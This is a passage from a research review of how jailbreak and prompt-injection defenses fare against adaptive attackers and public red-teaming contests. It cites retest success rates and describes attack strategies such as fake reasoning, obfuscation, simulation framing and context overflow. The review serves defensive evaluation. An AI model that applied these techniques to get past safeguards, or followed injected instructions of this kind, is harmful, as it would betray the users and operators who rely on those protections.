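| ReNeLLM | The request is part of a table or program | The request is part of a paragraph |
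| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to change its rules | Adds another instruction that favors compliance |
| Many-shot | Many examples of a model complying | More examples |
| Crescendo | A conversation that escalates gradually | The user's messages are encoded |
| Cipher | Two simple codes | Morse code |

Some of the alterations came from other strategies in the training data. ReNeLLM already uses the changes made to PAIR, and the detector had trained on encoded text in the cipher attacks before it was tested on an encoded version of Crescendo. These two tests therefore partly measure how well the detector handles new combinations of familiar parts. A test of new families would leave one whole strategy out of training at a time.

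Training the detector on all the imitations, rather than on repeated copies of the original examples, reduced the average success rate over familiar and altered attacks from 12% to about 1.3%. The success rate was about 40% lower when the strongest model wrote the imitations than when the weakest did, although stronger models did not always do better.

Many imitations were poor copies, such as a supposed cipher attack that decoded to a harmless question about keeping access to a network secure. Training on such examples might teach a detector to distrust encoded text in general, which would help against Morse code but also block harmless coded messages. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly in the experiment, but Peng and colleagues measured them on ordinary conversations, where coded messages are probably rare.

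How much harm this approach prevents depends heavily on how quickly the developer responds. Suppose a new jailbreak succeeds 100 times a day and the developer takes two days to notice it and retrain the detector. By then, 200 attacks have succeeded. If attackers then switch to altered versions and the retrained detector cuts their success 15-fold, the next 200 successful attacks take 30 days.

Developers also have to find the successful attack first. Peng and colleagues assume in their experiment that developers can identify harmful answers afterwards, even though they could not block them at the time. The researchers warn that rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer could cause serious harm. They also warn that attackers who learn how the system updates itself might design new strategies to exploit it. Their fixed set of test attacks included no such strategies.

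## Published defenses retested by attackers who adapt

In most of the tests described so far, nobody studied the defense and revised the attack until it worked. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did this to 12 published defenses and reported the results in October 2025. They tested ten of the defenses against prompt injection and only two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks.

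### How the attackers adapted

All the attacks repeated the same cycle. The attacker proposed prompts, scored how well they worked on the defended system, and used the most promising to write better ones. Nasr and colleagues ran four versions of this cycle, choosing for each defense the one they thought most likely to beat it.

The researchers used four kinds of attack. The first was GCG, the gradient search for a string, which they used only on RPO. The second was reinforcement learning. A language model with no safety training wrote a prompt, received the defended system's reply and a score, and revised the prompt over five rounds. It did this in 32 separate sessions for each target, and the researchers then adjusted its parameters to favor prompts that scored well. The third was an evolutionary search, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts using the target's replies and another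 model's grades. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. The fourth was an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defenses.

Automated scores can mislead the attacker too. StruQ is a defense meant to stop hidden text from dictating a model's answer. The model attacking it learned to repeat the target phrase many times, which raised its score but revealed little about the defense, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

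How long the attacking model trains also affects the result. Against another defense, Data Sentinel, the model scored poorly until partway through its training, when it found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly refined them. A tester who had stopped before then would have concluded that the defense was sound.

### Success rates before and after adaptation

The 12 defenses fall into four types:

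- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks trusted text with special symbols. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. RPO adds protective text that an optimizer has tuned against known attacks.
- **Training.** StruQ and MetaSecAlign train a model to ignore injected instructions, while Circuit Breakers trains it to break off harmful answers.
- **Detectors.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor flag suspicious text.
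- **Secret information.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the untrusted text, and treats failure as a sign of attack. MELON runs an agent a second time without the user's real request and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions.

Most of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out tasks such as managing a calendar while reading material that contains hidden instructions. An attack succeeds if the agent follows the hidden instructions.

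The table shows nine of the defenses. The earlier figure for MetaSecAlign comes from its developers. The earlier figure for Circuit Breakers averages ten tests in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), some of which used standard optimization methods rather than fixed prompts. Nasr and colleagues produced the other seven earlier figures by running AgentDojo's fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro with each defense added.

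| Defense | Type | Success of static or standard attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 3.8% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% |
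| MELON | Secret information | 0% | 89% |

The remaining three defenses did no better. Attacks using reinforcement learning got past RPO on 98% of requests and past StruQ in every case tested. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker got the model to do a task other than the assigned one with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

Some of these defenses did little even in the static test, since the fixed attack succeeded 30% of the time on Gemini with no defense. They looked much better on models that were already resistant. When the researchers added Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, static attacks succeeded 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded 99% of the time.

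PIGuard stopped the most adaptive attacks on Gemini, but it also reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Protect AI reduced that share by the same amount and stopped far fewer adaptive attacks.

Most of the successful attacks used known kinds of strategies. Nasr and colleagues skimmed the attacks that the evolutionary search had produced and noticed no completely new strategy, though they may have missed a few new ideas. The search had used encodings, other languages, unusual formats and disguises such as fake system messages, all of which were already public. A developer could have trained and tested a defense on all of these families and still seen it fail, because the attacker only needed a version of a known strategy that worked on that system. Covering known families is therefore a poor predictor of robustness to adaptive attackers, even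 when they invent no new family.

### Whether the static order survives

A static test could still be useful if it ranked defenses correctly. Nasr and colleagues did not set out to rank defenses, and they warn that their figures may not be comparable across defenses because they followed each original paper's procedure. Seven of the defenses can be compared more fairly because the researchers added each to the same four models and attacked it on the same benchmark. The next table shows the results for two of those models.

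| Added defense | Llama 3.3, static | Llama 3.3, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 1% | 61% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 23% | 95% | 0% | 71% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25% | 100% | 0% | 69% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Protect AI | 31% | 94% | 0% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 33% | 82% | 0% | 56% |
| PromptGuard | 35% | 99% | 0% | 75% |

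On Llama 3.3, PIGuard ranked first both in the static test and against adaptive attacks, but the static test predicted the other rankings poorly. Model Armor ranked sixth of seven in the static test and second against adaptive attacks, while Prompt Sandwiching fell from third to last. On GPT-5 Mini, the static test could not be used to rank the defenses because the fixed attack never worked, even without a defense. Adaptive attack success rates on that model ranged from 47% to 81%.

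The rank correlation between the seven defenses' static and adaptive rates is 0.20 on Llama 3.3, 0.34 on MetaSecAlign and 0.74 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With only seven defenses, even 0.74 could be chance. The adaptive rates are also rough, so differences of a few points between defenses are not meaningful. Each adaptive rate comes from a single run of the search on at most 80 scenarios, and the researchers left some scenarios out for Protect AI.

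Static attacks did better at ranking the four models that had no added defense. Success rates rose from 0% with static attacks to 75% with adaptive ones on GPT-5 Mini, from 5% to 96% on MetaSecAlign, from 30% to 100% on Gemini, and from 35% to 100% on Llama. A static test may therefore distinguish a fairly resistant model from a weak one while giving almost no idea of how often either will fail against adaptive attacks.

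### People compared with automated search

People and the evolutionary search attacked the same defense and model in 29 AgentDojo scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

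A success rate of 100% here means somebody eventually got through, even though most individual attempts failed. The contest also recorded the share of submissions that succeeded with and without a defense, for five defenses on six models each. The highest share against any defended model was 43.7%, and on several models the share was below 1%.

In 17 of those 30 comparisons, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defense than without it. With PromptGuard, the share on one Gemini model rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The defenses probably did not help the attackers. Participants did not know which models had a defense, and their skill and effort varied greatly, so a few people who repeated a working attack could have raised the share. But a strong defense should have lowered the share despite this noise, and only MELON did so consistently. It lowered the share on five of six models, in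 one case from 11.1% to 0.4%. MELON was fairly effective per attempt, but participants still produced 69 successful injections against it.

### Circuit Breakers, a defense meant for unseen attacks

Zou and colleagues designed Circuit Breakers to work without a list of known attacks. They reasoned that a model's internal activity while it writes a harmful answer does not depend on which jailbreak led to that answer. A defense that disrupts this activity should therefore stop new jailbreaks too.

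Their training uses two sets of text. For harmful answers, it reduces max(0, cos(r, r′)), where r is the original model's internal activity and r′ is that of the model in training. The cosine measures how closely their directions match, so r′ ends up roughly at right angles to r, and the model typically produces gibberish. For ordinary conversations and refusals, training reduces the distance ‖r − r′‖, which preserves the model's normal behavior.

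This design requires the developer to cover kinds of harm rather than kinds of attack. Zou and colleagues trained separate versions, each on one of six categories of harm, and found that protection in other categories depended on how close those categories were to the training category.

On Llama 3, the average success rate across nine attacks and a test with plain requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. None of the nine attacks was in the training data, but they were not entirely new to the developers, who had chosen some of the method's settings by testing on static attacks from HarmBench. Zou and colleagues limited their claim to conversations in which the user sends a single message.

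*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, an outside analysis posted days after the defense's code came out, argues that the original attacks all aimed for answers that begin in a similar way. Attacks with a different target were moderately successful, and a method guided by the model's internal activity broke the defense easily. The analysis also reports that the model refused 38.5% of a set of harmless prompts, up from 4%. Zou and colleagues had found a much smaller increase, from 2.2% to 6.2%, on conversations with real users.

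Not every new attack worked. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) describes a model that generates gibberish strings in bulk. Its developers had trained it on attacks against an undefended Llama 2, and when they tested it against a version with Circuit Breakers, it succeeded on only 10 of 520 requests. This supports the original claim to some extent because the strings were new to the defense, although nobody had adapted them to defeat it.

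Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, found that people did far better than automated attacks. They hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defended models through an ordinary chat window. Up to three people tried each of 240 requests, and each person had up to 30 minutes per request. The table compares their results with those of six automated single-message attacks. For the automated attacks, a request counts as broken if any of the six succeeded.

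| Defended model | Six automated attacks | People |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnet | 0% | 70.4% |
| Circuit Breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 68.3% | 87.9% |

Cygnet combines Circuit Breakers with other controls on the model's internal activity. It was the safest of the four models under automated attacks, but people broke it more often than they broke the model with Circuit Breakers alone. Cygnet's 0% under automated attacks comes from Zou and colleagues, who may have used a different system prompt, so that comparison is less reliable than the others. The other three models ranked in the same order in both tests.

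About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one message. The human attackers therefore had two advantages, ingenuity and longer conversations, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) suggests why conversation length would matter for this defense. In conversations that escalate gradually, models often represent their own harmful answers internally as harmless, and this tendency grows as the conversation continues. A defense that looks for harmful internal activity would then have little to detect.

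In the last retest, Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning against Circuit Breakers and succeeded on every HarmBench request they tried. Their attacking model received detailed feedback, including the probability the defended model assigned to the harmful answer. The success rates from these studies come from different models, requests and judges, so they are not directly comparable. However, the gap between 3.8% and 100% is far too large for those differences to explain. The original result was accurate for the nine attacks tested, but the prediction that it would extend to unseen attacks was wrong.

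### New attacks on an agent, and repeated attempts

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar gap in a commercial model. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) tested agent hijacking, which is prompt injection against AI agents, on an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This version resisted previously tested attacks much better than the one before it.

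Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then devised attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including travel booking and banking.

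Defenses that resisted old attacks did not resist the new ones. The new attacks also worked on tasks and in settings their creators had not used, which makes this a held-out test of the attack rather than the defense. An attacker may therefore need less information about a target than the experiment's design suggests.

In another experiment, CAISI measured how much repeating an attack helps. A language model's output is partly random, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% within 25 attempts.

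If attempts were independent, practically all of the attacks would have succeeded within 25 tries, but a fifth did not. The risk from repeated attempts was therefore higher than the single-attempt rate, but lower than a forecast that assumed independence.

Other retests had similar results. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) got past all eight prompt injection defenses they tested, with success rates above 50% against each. The pattern extends to defenses against malicious fine-tuning, which is retraining a model to remove its safeguards. In *One Step to the Side*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 of these defenses and concluded that the claims about them were incomplete because their developers had mostly tested them with fixed attacks.

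### Whether real attackers could do the same

One objection to these retests is that real attackers have less information. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the detectors' confidence scores, which a company would normally keep private. Their contest participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, whereas someone who plants instructions on a web page usually cannot see how the agent responds. A full description of the defense also helped, raising the search's success rate against MELON on Llama 3.3 from 76% to 95%.

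Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers usually assume that attackers know a system's design and have plenty of computing power, so that the result reflects the defense and not one attacker's limitations. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defense can be secure because breaking it would take an impossible amount of computation, as in cryptography, but they would not call a defense secure if a cluster of graphics processors could beat it in a day.

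Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), by contrast, argue in *Risk Under Pressure* that real attackers have finite budgets and choose methods by their return, so a defender can succeed by making attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. They think the main flaw in existing tests is that they ignore cost, since a request that a model grants immediately and one that it grants on the tenth try both count as successes.

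However, the resources that attacks use are hard to compare. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for such experiments, notes that researchers who attack image classifiers usually limit how much an image may change, but that prompts have no equivalent limit. Studies of language models therefore count queries, elapsed time or computing operations, and an attack that scores low on one measure can score high on another.

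Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation three attacks on ten small models used to succeed on half of a set of HarmBench requests. For one version of the model Tulu 3, GCG used an average of 521 trillion operations per request to reach that point, PAIR used 80 trillion, and an attack that picks from a few ready-made templates used 41 trillion.

Their results show why making one attack harder may achieve little. The largest of three Qwen models took 20 times the resources to attack with GCG as the smallest, but only about three times with the templates. An attacker trying to save resources would use the templates. On another Qwen model, safety training reduced PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%.

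The attacks also took little computing time in absolute terms. A GCG run on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on a single GPU, or about one to three minutes per request. The models were small and had no separate detectors, and the researchers allowed at most ten steps per attack, so these figures are weak evidence about well-guarded commercial systems. They do suggest that the computing power needed for an attack does not protect models of this kind.

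The query counts from Nasr and colleagues support the same conclusion. On Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defense, the evolutionary search needed a median of 13 queries to find its first success. With Spotlighting it needed 14, and with PIGuard 46. The highest median for any pairing of model and defense was 110, for MELON on GPT-5 Mini. These medians leave out the scenarios where the search failed, so they understate the effort somewhat. But most of the defenses hardly increased the number of queries a successful attack needed, so they also did badly by the standard that Ehghaghi and colleagues propose.

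Some attackers succeeded without privileged feedback. Li and colleagues hired red-teamers who had only a chat window, and their successful attacks on Circuit Breakers took 14 minutes on average. However, these red-teamers were professionals, and Li and colleagues note that human red-teaming costs far more than automated attacks, so a comparison at equal cost might give different results.

The objection is strongest for attackers who cannot practice on the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized GCG strings on one model and tried them on another, where the strings succeeded on only 15% of requests. A company that hides its detector's scores and bans accounts after repeated violations could keep many attackers in roughly this position. Nasr and colleagues themselves regard detectors as useful against unsophisticated attackers. An adaptive success rate of 95% therefore does not predict how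 often ordinary users will get through, but it does show that the static rate is not an upper limit. If anyone can download a defense, attackers can practice on it in private for as long as they like.

### Defenses that have held up so far

A few designs have done better against adaptive attacks. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) breaks the jailbreak detector JBShield and then proposes a replacement. JBShield raises an alarm only when it finds signs of both a harmful topic and a jailbreak in a model's internal activity. The paper's attack hides the signs of a harmful topic, so JBShield raises no alarm even though the signs of a jailbreak remain.

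Their replacement detector measures how strongly the model's activity points towards refusal at several layers and several positions in the prompt. This gives 15 numbers for each prompt, and the detector flags prompts with unusual combinations of them. The researchers calibrated it without any examples of jailbreaks, so it covered no known jailbreak categories. It still scored an AUC of 0.99 on the attack that had broken JBShield.

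They then attacked the new detector with full knowledge of its design, calibration data and threshold. The attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. This is a much better result for the defense than any in the retest by Nasr and colleagues, but the detector caught every example in only five of nine standard attack types, and *Revisiting JBShield* lists natural-sounding attacks as an unsolved problem. The team that attacked the detector had also built it. Data Sentinel's developers had likewise tested their own defense and reported that it missed almost no attacks, including some adapted to it, before outsiders broke it.

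Another group of designs limits what an attack can affect. In a plan-then-execute system such as CaMeL, an agent uses only the user's request to decide which actions to take, before it reads any untrusted material, so text hidden in an email cannot add a new action. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out because the study's attacks were certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Their finding that none of 12 defenses was robust therefore comes from a sample that excludes some of the strongest candidates.

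The protection has a drawback, since many tasks require an agent to read something before it can decide what to do. Nasr and colleagues recommend testing such systems on those tasks, where hidden text could still influence the agent's choices. The approach also has no direct equivalent for jailbreaks, because it separates the user's instructions from everyone else's, and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

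## Public red-teaming competitions

When Nasr and colleagues opened some of their targets to a public contest, at least one person succeeded in every scenario. In other contests, larger groups have attacked ordinary commercial models. Participants may use any attack they can think of, so the results bear directly on robustness to attacks outside the known categories. Most of this evidence concerns prompt injection rather than jailbreaks.

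### How a contest works

The organizer sets up simulated AI agents, gives each one a job and some rules, and tells participants what harmful result to aim for. Participants type attacks into a web page, see the agent's response immediately and try again. An automated judge decides which attacks succeeded, and the organizer pays prizes to the participants with the best results.

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* sets out the rules of a contest held in March and April 2025. Gray Swan, a security company that hosts contests on a site called the Arena, ran this one with the UK AI Security Institute. New tasks appeared in four weekly waves, and the models' names were hidden. Participants had to write every attack by hand and keep it secret until 30 days after the event. Anyone who disagreed with the automated judge could appeal to human experts.

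Half of the $171,800 prize fund went to the people who broke the most combinations of model and task. $45,000 was split across individual breaks, and $25,800 went to the first people to break every task in a wave on a given model. The rest went to newcomers and to people who found harmless requests that the models refused.

A static test can include only attacks that somebody has already written down. A contest rewards any attack that works on the target model, which can bring in new variants, new combinations and occasionally a new principle. But participants also see how each attempt fails and adapt, so a high success rate doesn't by itself show that the attacks were new.

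### HackAPrompt, 2023

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023) describes an early contest in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts. Each of its ten challenges inserted the participant's text into an application's instructions, such as those of a translation bot. Participants tried to make the model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. NIST calls this direct prompt injection. The set phrase was harmless, so participants did not have to overcome any safety training.

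The organizers had followed the best practices of the time and thought their instructions were robust. Participants solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days. Nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis.

The success rate depends on which prompts one counts. Participants tried about 560,000 prompts in a practice area, and 7.7% of them worked. They submitted roughly 42,000 for scoring, and 83.2% of those worked. A benchmark built from the submitted prompts would suggest that the models failed against most attacks.

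The contest also produced a technique new to Schulhoff and colleagues, which they named Context Overflow. ChatGPT often printed the required phrase and then kept writing, which did not count as a success. One team added thousands of extra characters to its prompt, leaving the model room for only a very short answer. Success against ChatGPT earned double points, so the discovery quickly raised scores.

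The technique was new, but it solved a problem that the scoring rules had created. Someone seeking detailed help with a crime would have little use for a method that cuts the answer short.

### The UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan challenge, 2025

The 2025 contest drew about three times as many attempts. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, a medical clerk had to keep other patients' records private. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed in every scenario.

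The success rates that Gray Swan (2025) published range from 1.47% for a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.49% for Llama 3.3. These are rates per attempt, so they are a poor measure of what the best attackers can do. Only one break counted for each pairing of a model and a scenario, and the top five participants tied at 924 breaks each, which is exactly 21 models times 44 scenarios. OpenAI's o3 joined the contest too late to attract many attacks, so these five people had probably broken every scenario on each of the other models.

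Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly by the user. Direct requests for prohibited content, such as malicious code or a scam, were the closest thing to jailbreaks in the contest and succeeded in 4.8% of sessions. The contest's overall rate would therefore be a poor estimate of how often jailbreaks work.

The researchers also tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on a robust model tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. Some attacks needed hardly any changes to work elsewhere. With one template, an attacker only had to swap in a different harmful task, and it succeeded on 45% to 58% of all tasks on three Gemini models.

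The team built the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark by filtering the winning attacks with a stricter judge and keeping up to five for each pairing of model and scenario, which left 4,700 attacks. They ran it on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. Models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most failed in nearly all scenarios with ten.

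The attacks therefore predicted failures on models that the participants had never attacked. However, those models came out at about the same time as the ones in the contest, and their developers had not yet been able to train on the benchmark.

### The indirect prompt injection competition, 2026

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked with CAISI and several AI companies to analyze a later Gray Swan contest. Every attack was an indirect injection. To succeed, it had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and keep the agent's final message from revealing it. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model judged the message.

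The conditions favored attackers. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack, and they knew exactly which action to trigger. Gray Swan also asked companies to switch off any separate detectors, so the results apply only to the models themselves.

In total, 464 people made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards these rates, and against Gemini in all 37. Another four scenarios, from a pilot round, did not count.

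More capable models were not reliably more robust. Dziemian and colleagues compared the attack success rate against each model with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, an advanced science test. The correlation was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were more robust. Dziemian and colleagues think training methods affect robustness more than capability does. In the 2025 contest, the link between capability and robustness was also weak.

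The team then selected 2,679 winning attacks and ran them on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* likewise emphasizes that attacks carried over from robust models to weaker ones but not the other way around.

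Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had beaten Qwen but failed on every closed model tested. The full benchmark has 276 attacks that came from Qwen, so at least a third of them didn't transfer to any of the closed models. A developer who collects attacks on an open model and runs them on a closed one could therefore get a success rate close to zero without learning much about the closed model. Attacks that have already beaten another robust model would be much more informative.

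A few attack templates worked across many scenarios and models. The largest group, 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. These attacks presented the conversation as a simulation and gave the agent fake controls for it.

### How many winning attacks were new?

The contest papers sort attacks by technique, not novelty, so any estimate of the share of new attack families is indirect. Schulhoff and colleagues documented 29 techniques in HackAPrompt, but drew them from earlier literature as well as the contest. Context Overflow is the main technique they present as new.

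The most detailed comparison uses data from a different contest, a Microsoft competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant protected by several published defenses. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) released the data in *LLMail-Inject*. Damianakis and Psounis compared 4,000 attack templates from this dataset with 4,663 from 13 benchmarks. They used six classes, defined by which part of the text the attacker changes to make the model comply. One attack can belong to several classes.

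| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmark attacks | Contest attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The command itself | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source of the text | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The supposed situation or role | 14% | 4% |
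| Output coercion | The form of the answer | 8% | 12% |

A language model assigned these labels, which closely matched one researcher's labels on a sample of 300. Every class in the contest also appears in the benchmarks, but in very different proportions. Obfuscation was about 13 times as common in the contest, where people faced real defenses, as in the benchmarks. A developer could therefore cover all six classes and still give almost no weight to obfuscation, which most attackers used.

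The table doesn't rule out new kinds of attack in the contest, because the labeling rules count any injection that fits no other class as instruction manipulation. It also mostly describes failed attempts, since only about 2% of submissions succeeded in this contest and a similar one.

Damianakis and Psounis offer a better test of whether their six classes are complete. They checked 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies and found none that required a seventh. But the classes are broad, so a new technique within one of them could still defeat a defense.

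In the 2026 contest, too, some of the most successful strategies were already known. Dziemian and colleagues grouped the attempts into 27 strategies. Planting fake reasoning, so that the model seems to have already approved the action, had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. The next two were telling the model to stop thinking about safety and offering rewards or making threats, both of which researchers had discussed long before.

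Fake reasoning is harder to classify. It could be called a new family, since it became an obvious thing to try only once models began writing out their reasoning. Damianakis and Psounis instead count it as structural spoofing, along with other invented parts of a conversation. Either way, it was no longer new in 2026. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had listed it among the most common strategies of the 2025 contest, and it still ranked first after a year of publicity.

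The choice of strategy made little difference, with success rates between 3.0% and 4.3% for 24 of the 27 strategies. This is partly because each attempt used four strategies on average, which makes the rates more similar. But it suggests that an attack's success depends less on its family than on how someone carries it out.

An attack family can also be well known to researchers but missing from the tests developers use. The 63 attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation used scenario framing, which is among the oldest ideas in jailbreaking. Damianakis and Psounis found no scenario framing in four benchmarks for agents, including AgentDojo. A model could get a perfect score on all four without being tested on the kind of attack that spread most widely in the contest.

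Together, the counts suggest that most winning attacks were new versions or combinations of known techniques. Nobody has measured the exact share, which would depend on how the attacks are classified.

### Do static scores predict contest results?

Two models, MetaSecAlign and Gemini 2.5 Pro, appear in both the 2026 contest and the retest by Nasr and colleagues. In the retest, static attacks succeeded 5% of the time against MetaSecAlign and 30% of the time against Gemini. Gemini was also the weaker of the two in the contest, so the static results matched the contest's ranking.

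The static test was less useful for judging MetaSecAlign's security. MetaSecAlign faced fewer scenarios because it cannot process images, but contest participants still broke it often enough to supply 217 attacks for the benchmark, compared with 44 for Claude Opus 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues provide a second comparison, between the contest and a fixed set of its winning attacks that they ran afterwards. In both, the Claude models were the most robust and the open models were generally among the weakest. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had by far the highest attack success rate in the contest, did better on the fixed set than two other models. The fixed attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL and 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. This comparison makes static tests look better than they are, because the fixed set came from the same contest and included attacks that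 had already beaten each model.

Static tests can't rank strong models once all of them pass. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Contests can still separate such models, since the highest attack success rate in 2026 was 17 times the lowest.

The results of one contest may also help predict those of another. Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's models in both 2025 and 2026, although the models, scenarios and many of the attacks had changed. However, Anthropic co-sponsored the first contest, and sponsors received the attack data, so its later models may have done well partly because the company had studied those attacks.

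### Prizes, people and time

Prizes influence which attacks people look for. The 2025 rules paid for breaking as many pairings of model and task as possible, with no bonus for a new technique. A participant with one working template could earn more by reusing it on other models than by inventing another. The bounty for breaking every task in a wave also favored attacks that work on many tasks. Contests with such rules are good at finding universal attacks but probably understate how many different kinds of attack would work.

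Automated red-teaming has the same problem, and an experiment shows that it matters. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports a test of two attack programs against a small model. One found 7,132 working injections and the other found 4,282. Researchers retrained the model on each collection and then attacked it with three methods it had not seen. The most successful of these worked on 19 of 40 tasks after training on the larger collection and 11 of 40 after training on the smaller one.

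The test is small, but the larger collection also produced the weaker defense in three of the team's four setups. *PIPETTE* (2026), the paper behind the report, suggests that the more successful program was applying the same few strategies to more tasks. Its remedy is to give the attacking program an extra reward for each technique it has not used before. A contest could likewise offer extra prize money for new techniques, if its judges could agree on what counts as new.

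In the 2026 contest, the top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The mix of attacks therefore reflects their habits, and another group might well favor different techniques.

The time limit probably also kept some attacks from being found. The main part of the 2026 contest lasted two weeks, and successes against each model accumulated at a roughly constant rate until the end. Participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked, although many later successes may have repeated earlier ones.

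Results also depend on what attackers can see. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to make an assistant reveal a secret file by emailing it. The assistant received more than 6,000 emails and never leaked the secret. If attacks had worked at the 0.5% rate seen against Claude Opus 4.5 in the contest, about 30 would have succeeded.

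The assistant used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, which may explain part of the difference. It was also instructed not to reply to emails, so attackers got almost no feedback. Early on, it noted in its memory that the messages looked like a security exercise. The result is reassuring about strangers who send emails with little feedback, but much less so about attackers who can practice on a copy of the system.

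Harder targets require more skill. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports a ten-day contest with 217 active participants. About 98% solved the introductory task, but about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defense.

Gray Swan's contests have the same problem. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalls that participants in the company's first jailbreak contest in 2024 could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. Attacking agents now takes much more technical knowledge, and Fredrikson believes fewer people are both able and willing to do it. A falling success rate from one contest to the next could therefore mean that models have improved or that fewer skilled people took part.

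The October 2026 relaunch is meant to address this with training for beginners and a contest with $300,000 in prizes. New scenarios appeared every week until early November, which made it harder for participants or developers to prepare for specific tasks. Fredrikson also told Kahn that all models on the public site now have guardrails. If these include the separate detectors that were switched off in the earlier contest, the results should better reflect what attackers face in real products.

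### When winning attacks become a benchmark

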